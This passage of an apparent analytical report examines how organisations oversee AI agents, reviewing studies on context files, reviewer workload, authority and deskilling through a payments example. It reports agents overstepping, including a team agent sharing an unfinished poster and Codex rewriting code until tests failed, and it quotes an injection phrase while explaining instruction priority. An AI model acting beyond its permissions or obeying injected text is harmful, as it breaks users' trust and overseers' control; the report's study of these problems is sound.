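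Neither argument proves that an agent can't acquire such knowledge. Computers have learned to recognise faces from huge numbers of labelled examples, although nobody has written down how to do it. An agent might likewise learn a buyer's habits from years of decisions if somebody had recorded the decisions and what the buyer knew at the time, but a phone call with the pottery leaves no such record.

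*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles a test of Naur's claim, though it was not intended as one. An agent described five small Python libraries in files that used every combination of five kinds of instruction, such as an overview or details of the main functions. An agent then had to rebuild each library from one of these files alone. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, about 13% of the rebuilt libraries passed all the original tests. With Gemma 4, a smaller model, none did. Including more kinds of instruction did not reliably help. But the failures may reflect poor documentation, since an agent wrote the descriptions and a person might have written better ones.

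### Google's study of a team agent

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed field evidence. The authors all work at Google, and some of them built the agent they studied, which they call Team Agent. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used it over five months. It had its own account, so teams could give it access to chats, documents, code and bug reports as they would a new colleague. People could ask it for help, but it also acted unprompted, for example by filing bugs, scheduling meetings and creating documents. Each team's agent had its own memory.

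In June and July 2026, researchers who had not helped build the agent interviewed 17 of its users from 11 teams, choosing people with both good and bad opinions of it. Many of the bad experiences happened because nobody had told the agent things that everyone on the team knew.

Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and authoritative. It cited old or speculative notes in discussions "like it's the law of the land", as one user put it. When two versions of a document differed because the team had revised it, the agent flagged a contradiction in a comment. Developers on one team found a mass of these comments one morning and lost time dealing with them. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened.

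Better records could prevent much of this. A team could mark each file as a draft, as current or as replaced by another. But somebody would have to label every file and update the labels as the work changed, whereas colleagues remember which plan the team dropped last month. In another mistake, the agent tagged a team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs because it treated an executive as somebody who fixes bugs. A list of who handles which kind of bug would probably have helped.

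It is harder to say what anyone should have written down in the case of an unfinished poster. A participant had the poster in the team's folder and told colleagues in the chat that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show it. Team Agent then posted the link. It had permission to read the file, but the participant did not want anyone to see it yet, and most colleagues would have understood that from the message. Teams could hide a file from the agent by tagging it "#NoAgent", but the participant would have had to foresee the problem. Qadri and colleagues point out that having access to information does not make it socially acceptable to share it.

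Team Agent also mistook lively debate for conflict. When people on one team offered different points of view in a discussion, it suggested that they meet to resolve their differences, and they had to turn down a meeting none of them wanted. Similar interventions worked well elsewhere. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent asked two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread, and another participant was glad when it suggested a meeting to end a long exchange. Qadri and colleagues think the agent could measure a conversation, for example by counting messages, but did not understand what the exchange meant to the people in it. A written rule about the number of messages would have the same weakness. This is the study's best evidence that some context is hard to write down.

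### The privacy dilemma

The developers kept each person's private conversations with Team Agent out of the context it used in group chats. This protected confidences, but it also stopped the agent from using information that people wanted it to act on. One participant contrasted the agent with a good programme manager, who can let something heard in private shape a decision without repeating it to the group.

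The garden centres would face the same difficulty with the grower who is ill. The buyer can keep her illness private by recording only the instruction to pay her within a week, but that works only because the buyer knows in advance how the illness should change the way the agent treats her. If the grower later asks to deliver half an order, the agent will have no record of why she might need to.

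Participants also worried about memory shared between channels. One did not want the agent to repeat information from a group of 20 people in a group of 1,500. Another wanted it to have access to what a team's leaders discussed among themselves and to use discretion about what it repeated. Some participants couldn't rely on that discretion, so they moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to places the agent couldn't access, which left it with even less information about the team. Software was only part of the problem, since one participant said that even the engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information to share widely.

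### Consent and earned autonomy

People were more patient with the agent's mistakes if they felt they had chosen to work with it. Some saw it as their team's own experiment and accepted its early failures. Another felt it had been "thrust upon us" and resented most of what it did unprompted. Everyone had signed a consent form before the agent joined their team, and it could send private messages only to people on an approved list. Even so, one participant did not remember anyone agreeing to receive private messages. Qadri and colleagues suggest that a team administrator's choices, and how the administrator explains them, can undermine a consent process that looks sound.

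Participants also thought the agent had too much freedom at the start. One pointed out that a junior employee gets easy tasks first and more power after doing them well. Some teams tried this with Team Agent. One kept it to low-stakes work in its own chat, where people could correct any mistakes. Qadri and colleagues also recommend starting with tight limits and giving the agent more independence as it proves trustworthy.

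This is sensible, but an agent that does one task well may not do others well. Participants found Team Agent very good at some tasks, such as debugging, and very bad at others, a combination they rarely saw in people. An agent should therefore earn independence separately for each kind of task. The garden centres might let their agent pay routine invoices after a month of good work, but that record would not show that it could settle a dispute with a supplier. Team Agent's memory was also opaque. One participant asked it to respond less often, and it agreed, but the participant had no idea what had changed in its memory. A steward would find it difficult to correct a memory they could not inspect.

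### Benefits, and what the interviews leave open

Some participants valued Team Agent highly, and one called it a "lifesaver". It summarised discussions, took over administrative work and connected related projects. When one team's technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and everyone had overlooked. The lead approved it. The agent also found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. In examples like these, the agent could find what it needed in the records.

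The interviews can't show whether the benefits outweighed the disruption, because Qadri and colleagues did not measure the time people saved or lost, or how often each kind of mistake occurred. They used the agent to explore how people react to such a system, not to evaluate a finished product. Eleven of the 17 participants were software engineers, four had used the agent for only a week, and all worked at a company that is unusually keen on new technology. No team tried a version of the agent with better documentation, so the study can't show how many of the failures a good context file would have prevented.

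### Experiments with context files

Almost all controlled experiments on context files are in software, where researchers can give an agent the same task with and without a file and test the result. Gloaguen and colleagues did this with four combinations of agent and model. They used 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written context files, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard set of programming problems from projects that had none.

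Model-generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench and by 2 points on the other tasks. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Generated files also raised the cost of a task by 20 to 23% on average, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

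The agents did act on the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Project overviews did not help them find the right code sooner, probably because the agents could find it by searching. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping only instructions that the project's other documents do not contain.

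Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no clear effect on success in 288 runs with two agents. Claude Code completed 53% of its attempts without a file and 56% with one, and OpenAI's Codex completed 59% and 57%. Khatri examined the attempts that nearly succeeded and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. In one, the agent built what the task required but introduced a bug. But the study used only 17 tasks, which Khatri calculates gave it a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference.

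Other research is more favourable to context files. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that a context file cut the median time to complete a task by about 29% and the average amount of text the agent produced by about 20%. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports that another evaluation, *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found that rules files improved success.

An example from Khatri's experiment suggests one reason for the disagreement about cost. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes to run. With the warning, Claude Code ran it less often and finished about 24% sooner on average. The comparison covers only five tasks, but it makes sense that a file can save work by supplying a fact that would take the agent a long time to discover. A file that requires extra checks on every task, or describes what the agent can easily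 look up, will add work.

We can't learn much from this about payments like the one to the pottery. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task as a detailed specification, because many of the originals were too vague to test. This made the experiment fairer, but it also supplied some of the context that a file might have provided. They tested whether the code worked, not whether it respected an agreement that somebody had made by phone. The experiments are therefore evidence against files that describe everything, but much weaker evidence about a file that records one important fact the agent can't find any other way. Since the agents mostly followed their instructions, such a file would probably work.

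### How a file can make an agent worse

Following instructions faithfully can make an agent's work worse. Dhuri gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and compared their work with and without it. Codex passed 99% of his hidden tests without the file and 68% with it, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One was to add idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from, say, charging a customer twice. The other was to do exactly what the task asked, and Codex added the keys even though the tasks did not ask for them.

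A neutral file of the same length didn't hurt Codex's performance, so the rules themselves probably caused the drop. But the drop was measured on six small programs that Codex attempted once each, and Dhuri wrote both the file and the tests. With more runs or a better-worded file, the effect might have been much smaller. The garden centres could easily create a similar conflict. They might require the agent to pay small suppliers within a week, but also to hold the pottery's invoices until the buyer has checked the crates. The steward should say which rule takes priority.

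Rules also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 74% of the files that configure AI tools had never changed since they were added, though some may still have been accurate. The paper also cites a survey of 356 public repositories, 23% of which had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed.

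Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which an outdated instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

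According to Xu and Wu, agents follow outdated context files over the current code because of a safety measure. Developers train models to give instructions priority over anything they read while working, so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't take over an agent. The agent receives the context file as an instruction but sees the current code only when it opens a file during its work, so the context file takes priority.

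Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agents to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4% to 91%, and the tests passed in every run. A steward can also use the reports to find which lines of the documentation need correcting.

But the file was the outdated source in every one of these projects. The sentence would do harm where the file is right and the existing practice is wrong. When the garden centres first write down the rule "Hold the pottery's invoices", their records will show years of prompt payments to the pottery, and an agent told to prefer existing practice might pay the next invoice too. The steward can avoid this by separating rules from descriptions. Old payments shouldn't override a rule, but the agent should check a description,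 such as "The pottery charges £4 a pot", against the latest price list.

### The cost of moving context

Even accurate context takes work to pass on. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) uses the term "contextual transaction cost" for the burden of making what one person or agent knows usable by another. People who work together rely on shared history and informal corrections, but an agent needs somebody or something to select the context, put it into a form it can use and check the result. Liu's formula adds up the computing and delay involved, the number of handovers, the detail lost in summaries, the gradual change in meaning, and the effort of checking and governing it all. Dividing work among several agents is worthwhile only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and better checking outweigh the extra context, computing and risk.

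Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven arrangements of agents. Arrangements in which agents shared a record mostly did better than those that copied a human hierarchy or committee. But the simulation assumed that closely connected tasks take more effort to coordinate, so its results illustrate the theory more than they test it. Liu also ran real models on a few tasks. In 12 runs with commercial models, a single agent scored 92 for quality and agents with a shared record scored 94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Liu's measure of efficiency, the single agent scored 81 and the agents with a shared record scored 45, partly because that measure penalises moving context.

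The idea is still useful for deciding how many people should relay a fact. Suppose the garden centres' buyer tells a steward to hold the pottery's invoices until somebody has opened the crates and checked the pots. The steward shortens this to "check delivery before paying". The agent finds a delivery note and reports that it has checked the delivery, so the clerk approves the payment. The instruction to open the crates has been lost, though nobody lied or was careless. If the buyer writes the rule and the clerk can read the original wording, there are fewer chances for details to be lost.

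Sometimes it takes less time to ask someone than to write down what they know. If a supplier sends two invoices a year and asking the buyer about each takes five minutes, that is ten minutes a year. Writing, testing and reviewing a rule could easily take an hour. If the supplier sends 200 invoices a year, asking would take nearly 17 hours, so the rule is worth writing.

### Newer models and agent memory

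Xu and Wu tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and Dhuri's agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so models from autumn 2026 still have these problems. More capable models may need less documentation, because they can work out more from the records. Claude Code, for instance, noticed nearly all the outdated files, but it needed to be told what to do about them.

Memory could help with what the records leave out, since an agent that remembers corrections would need to be told about the pottery only once. The experiments can't show how well this works, because Xu and Wu switched off Claude Code's automatic memory and Dhuri's agents remembered nothing from one step to the next. Team Agent had a memory, but its users worried about what it stored and where that might reappear. A remembered correction can also go out of date, just as a written one can. Liu warns that when several agents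 share a memory, they can all end up relying on a mistake in it.

A steward also cannot assume that an agent will follow a rule throughout a long task. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) describes research in which agents became less likely to comply as they wrote more code in a session. Dhuri looked for the same effect but could not confirm it.

### What to write down, enforce or leave with a person

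The evidence best supports short context files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends including only unusual constraints and rules that prevent failures, and only when a capable agent would probably miss them and couldn't easily discover them. The pottery agreement qualifies, but a general description of how the garden centres pay suppliers doesn't. If a fact is already recorded elsewhere, such as in a price list or a list of who handles which bugs, the file should direct the agent there, because a copy would also have to be kept up to date.

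Rules belong in software when breaking them would do serious harm and a computer can check compliance. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool for coding agents that picks out the constraints in an instruction file, has a model restate each one clearly, and turns them into checks that run while the agent works. According to Dhuri, agents followed the rules 88% of the time with these checks and 67% of the time when the rules were only in the prompt. Some of the checks still rely on a model's judgement, so they are less certain than a bank's refusal to release a payment. Rules in software can also become outdated, and they need an owner as much as written rules do.

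People, rather than agents, should make decisions that depend on judging how other people are feeling or whether they are ready for something, such as whether a debate has turned into a quarrel or whether a colleague is ready to show a poster. They should also handle rare cases that would take more work to document than to answer, and cases that depend on information that changes faster than its owner can update the written version. A referral rule, such as one based on the supplier's name, can send some of these cases to the right person.

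The payment to the pottery needs a written reason, a hold in the payment software, and a buyer who opens the crates and taps the pots.

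## Do reviewers have the time, authority and reason to object?

A clerk who could recognise a wrong payment may still approve it because the next payment is waiting, the finance director would overrule a refusal, or nobody will ask the clerk about it.

### How many checks fit into a day

Checking a payment properly means opening the invoice, the order and the delivery record and comparing the bank details. If that takes three minutes, the garden centres' 1,000 daily payments would take 50 hours to check, enough work for about seven reviewers on seven-hour days. A single reviewer working without a break would have 25 seconds for each payment.

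Reviewers see a share s of the day's 20 wrong payments (the referral rate for errors) and stop a share d of those they see (the catch rate). They therefore stop 20sd wrong payments, and 20(1 − sd) get through. Under the approval model, reviewers see every payment, so s is 1.

| Arrangement | Payments checked | Hours of checking | s | d | Wrong payments that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
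| Approval, about seven reviewers | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Approval, one hurried reviewer | 1,000 | 7 | 1 | 0.3 | 14 |
| Exceptions, one reviewer | 100 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 6.5 |

The values of s and d are assumptions, and a real company would have to measure its own. Exceptions let fewer mistakes through than approval if s times the catch rate for referred payments is greater than the catch rate under approval. For exceptions to do better than the hurried reviewer, s has to be above 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, so the referral rules must pick out at least seven of the 20 wrong payments. Exceptions can't do better than seven unhurried reviewers, because s would have to be above 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1.

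The exception model can beat full staffing only if people check a short queue better than a long one. They might, because 15% of the 100 referred payments are wrong, compared with 2% of the full 1,000. A clerk like the one in Dell'Acqua's model, who thinks checking is worth the effort only when the chance of a mistake is above 5%, would check the referred payments but would approve the full queue without checking it.

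The referral rules also have to do much better than chance. If 100 payments were referred at random, two would be wrong on average, and about 18 of the day's 20 wrong payments would get through, more than with the hurried reviewer. The reviewer in the table has two hours left over, enough to check 40 of the 900 payments that went straight through. Since only five of those 900 are wrong, these checks would find about one mistake a week, and the company would need months to estimate s.

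If a reviewer costs £20 an hour, full staffing costs £900 a day more than the exception model and stops 4.5 more wrong payments, which is £200 for each one stopped. A company whose wrong payments usually cost it more than £200 should hire the extra reviewers. The compost invoice, for example, is for £14,200. When a manager complains that nobody has time to check every payment, the company may just be unwilling to pay for the checks. The shortage is more serious when a check depends on something only one person knows, such as what was said in the phone call with the pottery, because the company can't hire more people who know it.

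### A software company that doubled its reviewers' load

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

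The company reached the target in the tenth month, and by then it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

Reviewers did not keep up, and the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on about 39% of pull requests at first and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code and found nothing wrong.

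Because the volume had tripled, people still reviewed more changes in total. If the 89% figure applies to early 2025, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests then. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and people reviewed about 211 of them. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

He and colleagues did not find a surge of faulty code. The share of pull requests that were merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers had allowed for how busy the developers were.

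Possible reasons are that the earlier human reviews caught few serious faults, that the AI reviewers caught them instead, or that the damage had not appeared yet. He and colleagues regard the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss faulty changes that nobody reversed, failures in live systems, and code that will be hard to maintain. A steady merge rate is especially weak evidence, because lenient reviewers merge more. Nobody planted errors to test the reviewers, so the share of errors they caught is unknown both before and after the change.

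Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those attributed to AI were as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to decision. The thinner review is therefore more likely to come from volume and company policy than from trust in AI. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, in effect adopting an exception model.

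That policy eased the delays by sending fewer changes to careful review, not by making that review faster. Among changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth had once taken at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold rose to 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

The estimates of how much AI raised output compare each developer with colleagues whose use of AI did not change, but the figures on review track one company over time, without a comparison group. That company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools.

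### Tired reviewers

Counting payments per hour ignores the possibility that a reviewer may check less carefully later in the day. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, argue that constantly monitoring AI tools wears people out. For Boston Consulting Group (BCG), they surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies.

Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that workers who had to do a lot of AI oversight, such as reading and interpreting a model's text, put in 14% more mental effort than those who had to do little. They also reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Of the workers who had experienced "brain fry", 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of those who had not. Brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support.

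These findings are all self-reported, and jobs that require a lot of oversight may be more tiring for other reasons. BCG also sells advice on how to reorganise work around AI. Some respondents thought they were making more small mistakes, but the survey did not test whether tired people overlook more of an AI system's errors. The survey is reasonable evidence that oversight feels like hard work, and companies should take that into account.

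They often don't, according to Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, an article based on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations. The person who drafted a report used to do about 80% of the work, and the reviewer did the rest. Now somebody who knows little about the subject can use AI to generate a plausible 50-page report in half an hour, and an expert spends hours correcting it, so the proportions have reversed. Some reviewers cope by leaving problems uncorrected. Tate and Yang did not measure any of this, but a company working out how much time AI saves its writers should subtract the extra time its reviewers spend.

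A company can reduce the work by making each check easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research in which people looked more carefully at AI output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. It criticises managers who simply tell reviewers to be more careful, because this "treats attention as a personality trait". If the garden centres displayed the delivery record and the supplier's notes beside each invoice, a check might take one minute. Checking all 1,000 payments would then take under 17 hours, which is enough work for between two and three reviewers.

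*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how thoroughly to check the result. The first checks find obvious errors, while deeper ones require redoing the work or consulting an expert. In the model, a slight change in the ability of the worker or the system can make the worker switch abruptly from delegating with checks to delegating without any. If real reviewers behave like this, a manager who expects checking to decline gradually may get no warning before it stops.

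### Is human checking the scarce resource?

Catalini, Hui and Wu's working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on the shortage of human checking. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) They argue that the cost of having an agent do a task is falling fast as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on human time and experience.

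In Catalini and colleagues' model, a company can safely give a task to an agent only if the agent can do it for less than a person's wage and a person can verify it within the verification budget, the most the company will pay for the check. They define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply enough minus the share that people can verify cheaply enough, and they expect it to widen.

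The cost of verifying a task is w × t ÷ S, where w is the verifier's wage, t is the time it takes to learn the true outcome, and S is the verifier's experience. Someone can learn whether the compost invoice is right as soon as they open the delivery record, but learning whether a business strategy was right may take years. Catalini and colleagues count that whole period as a cost because the verifier remains responsible for any mistake. Experience makes checks quicker but also raises wages. An expert who works twice as fast for three times the pay costs 50% more per check.

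The theory predicts that companies will hire expert checkers where mistakes are expensive for them, for example because a court or regulator would hold them liable, and let agents work unchecked elsewhere. Once there are too many outputs for people to check them all, companies will have to sample and select cases, as under the exception model. Catalini and colleagues also warn that having AI check AI produces false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots. The software company that He and colleagues studied now relies heavily on AI to check AI.

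One weakness is that the paper classes any check a machine can do as ordinary production. This leaves people, by definition, with only the checks no machine can do, so these are unsurprisingly the bottleneck. How much checking is left for people matters more, and the theory cannot determine that. A script could look for missing delivery notes at almost no cost, for example. Catalini and colleagues accept that some work, such as a mathematical proof, is easy to verify, but they do not measure how much of an ordinary company's work is like this.

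They also argue that companies will buy too little verification, because each pays the full cost of its own checks while everyone shares some of the benefit. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds that this does not always follow. It models firms that choose how much AI capacity to buy and how intensively to verify what the agents do. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner earns less from verifying than they had expected. If the firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would make society better off. If they do share one, verification has the added benefit of making losses less likely for everyone. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification then raises welfare, even in cases where simply adding verification would not.

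Both arguments are theoretical, and which one applies probably depends on who bears the loss. The garden centres lose their own money when they pay for broken pots, so they have a good reason to check. When a benefits agency wrongly stops somebody's payments, the claimant bears most of the harm, so the agency may well check too little unless the law makes it pay.

The theory is also hard to test, because Catalini and colleagues predict that the damage from unverified work will stay hidden for a long time. The theory could therefore still be right despite the flat rate of reversals at the software company. Only a separate search for faults, such as a thorough audit of code that no person reviewed, could show whether that damage exists.

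### Who really decides

A reviewer who has enough time may still have little influence. In an organisation, the person with the right to make a decision often does not control it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority, and argues that real authority depends on who has the information. A manager who knows too little to choose will usually accept a better-informed subordinate's recommendation if their interests are close enough, so the subordinate has real authority even though the manager formally approves the decision.

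The garden centres' single clerk has formal authority over all 1,000 payments. At three minutes each, the clerk can learn enough to judge 140 of them in seven hours. For most of the other 860, the agent's proposal determines what happens. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and a clerk with 25 seconds per payment has both problems. Their theory is about people, who have interests of their own and may hide what they know, but the clerk can end up depending on an agent even if it has no motives.

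The agent can also gain influence by choosing what the clerk sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. Suppose the screen for the pottery's invoice offers two choices: pay today and take a 2% discount, or pay in 30 days. The clerk can choose either, but the screen doesn't offer the option of holding the payment until the buyer has opened the crates. A button marked "hold and ask the buyer" would help, as long as it actually delays the payment.

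Overseeing reviewers too closely can discourage them from investigating. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that, in Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates have less reason to gather information if their superior is well informed and likely to intervene. If the finance director reopens and personally decides every payment the clerk holds, the clerk may stop ringing suppliers. The director could encourage the clerk to investigate by promising to let the clerk decide payments below, say, £10,000. The director would then give up some control and have to accept some decisions they disagree with.

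### When approving is the safe choice

Real authority is of little use to reviewers who end up worse off when they use it. Suppose the clerk has looked at a payment and thinks there is a probability p that it is wrong. Approving a wrong payment brings blame, which we can treat as a penalty of E, and holding up a correct one brings complaints, a penalty of D. A justified hold brings no penalty. The expected penalty is then p × E for approving and (1 − p) × D for holding, so the clerk is better off holding the payment only if p is greater than D ÷ (D + E).

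If managers care equally about delaying a correct payment and approving a wrong one, the clerk will hold any payment that is more likely than not to be wrong. If they complain about needless delays but never trace a wrong payment back to the person who approved it, the clerk needs to be certain before holding anything. If they also complain about justified holds, the clerk is better off approving even payments that are definitely wrong, and has no reason to open the records because nothing in them would change the decision.

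The company's interests are different. Suppose an unnecessary delay costs it £50 in staff time and goodwill, and a wrong payment costs it £950 on average. By the same formula, it should want the clerk to hold any payment with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. It may therefore be punishing clerks for holding payments that it should want them to hold. Staff targets for the number of debt notices created much the same problem in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

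Punishing mistakes more harshly could easily make things worse. Blaming the clerk for the payment to the pottery would teach nobody anything, and people who fear blame may refuse far too much or refer everything to someone else. It would usually be better to stop penalising reasonable holds, and to blame the clerk only for mistakes that were visible in the records and that there was time to find.

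Liqun Liu (2021) suggests another remedy in a theoretical paper, *Constraining to Motivate*. Liu argues that people whose careers depend on how their decisions look may avoid the effort of gathering information and take whichever action is politically safe. Restricting their choices can restore the incentive to find out more. For instance, the garden centres could remove the ordinary approve button whenever a supplier's bank details have changed. The clerk would then have to record the result of a phone call to the supplier or pass the case to someone who will call.

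### What UK recruiters did with low scores

*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports evidence that employers were often letting recruitment tools decide which applicants went through. The tools scored how well each applicant suited a job. Most employers believed that the tools only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and made the choice.

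Managers gave most of their attention to the highest scorers. The ICO frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to review the scores or answers of applicants near the bottom. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject the applicants.

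A manager can therefore weigh up one person's application while an algorithm in effect rejects another's for the same job. The average review time would hide this, since it might show that the manager spent several minutes on each application.

Managers who behave this way would have the authority to override a low score but almost no reason to look for one that is wrong. If 300 people apply and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing everyone takes 25 hours, and the manager needs only a handful of people to interview. A bad hire will cause the manager trouble for months, whereas a good applicant whom the tool wrongly marked red will work somewhere else, and the manager will never find out. This explanation is an inference, and the ICO's findings do not establish how common the practice is among UK employers.

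Under the ICO's test, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Employers must either meet that standard for every candidate or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. The ICO also rejects the argument that human involvement in designing a tool is enough, because design happens long before anyone applies. So even if a steward carefully set up an agent's context, the agent's later decisions about people would be no less automated under UK law. Reviewing exceptions would not change the legal status of the unreviewed decisions either.

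### Signs of real authority

To find out who has real authority over an agent, an auditor has to look at what happens when somebody objects, because an organisation chart shows only who has formal authority.

Each agent should have a named owner who can change how it works. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of Basware, an invoicing software company, argues that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". On this view, the executive who decided that one clerk would check 1,000 payments a day is accountable for that decision, and the clerk is accountable only for the checks they had a real chance to make. This would address much of the worry about moral crumple zones. Most of the people ITPro quotes work for companies that sell technology, but following this advice doesn't require buying anything.

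The owner, or a deputy, also needs the power to suspend the agent without asking permission. The garden centres could test this by having the deputy stop all payments on an ordinary Friday afternoon. If the deputy has to wait until Monday for someone with the right password, they don't have that power in practice. A company also needs another way to pay its suppliers, or it will be very reluctant to switch off the agent, whatever its policy allows.

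Individual reviewers need similar freedom on a smaller scale. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) is about research, but its test for a substantive approval applies equally well here. The reviewer must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. At the garden centres, this would mean the clerk can open the delivery record, ask the warehouse to look in the crates, and hold the payment until the warehouse answers.

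Nobody should suffer for a reasonable objection. A written assurance is weak evidence of this, because people pay more attention to what happens to their colleagues. An auditor could check whether time spent on holds counts against a clerk's targets, and whether clerks who often object get worse appraisals than clerks of similar accuracy who don't. The company should expect some objections to be mistaken. If it wants clerks to hold every payment with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, many of their holds will turn out to be unnecessary.

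A careful reviewer of an accurate agent would approve almost everything, so a 99% approval rate or very few overrides need not mean rubber-stamping, although some of the people ITPro quotes treat them as a sign of it. Logged reasons are more informative if reviewers must give them for approvals as well as refusals. If only refusals require a reason, approving becomes easier than refusing, which is the danger Sterz and colleagues describe. At ten seconds each, reasons for 1,000 payments would take nearly three hours a day, but reasons for 100 referred payments would take about 17 minutes. A clerk could type "Delivery note seen, crates not opened" in a few seconds, and the buyer would know from it that something was wrong.

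The log should also record who overruled an objection and why. An auditor could then check what happened to each of the last 20 payments that the garden centres' buyer put on hold. If head office released most of them the same afternoon without ringing the buyer, head office is still deciding which suppliers get paid.

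## Do organisations keep the people and skills that oversight needs?

After years of opening crates, a buyer for garden centres can hear when a pot is cracked, and a clerk learns to spot a suspicious invoice by matching thousands of ordinary ones. Once an agent does the matching, the clerks get less practice, and the company may decide it needs fewer of them. Oversight could then get worse even if the remaining reviewers have plenty of time and authority.

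### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic controls handled normal operation and a person took over when something went wrong.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hardest. Operators usually take over because something has failed, so they need more skill than normal. But automation has removed the routine work that kept them skilled. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. Bainbridge adds that operators gain this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.

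Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic controls doesn't have that time.

The effects of losing skills may not appear for a generation. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later operators would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would have so little to do.

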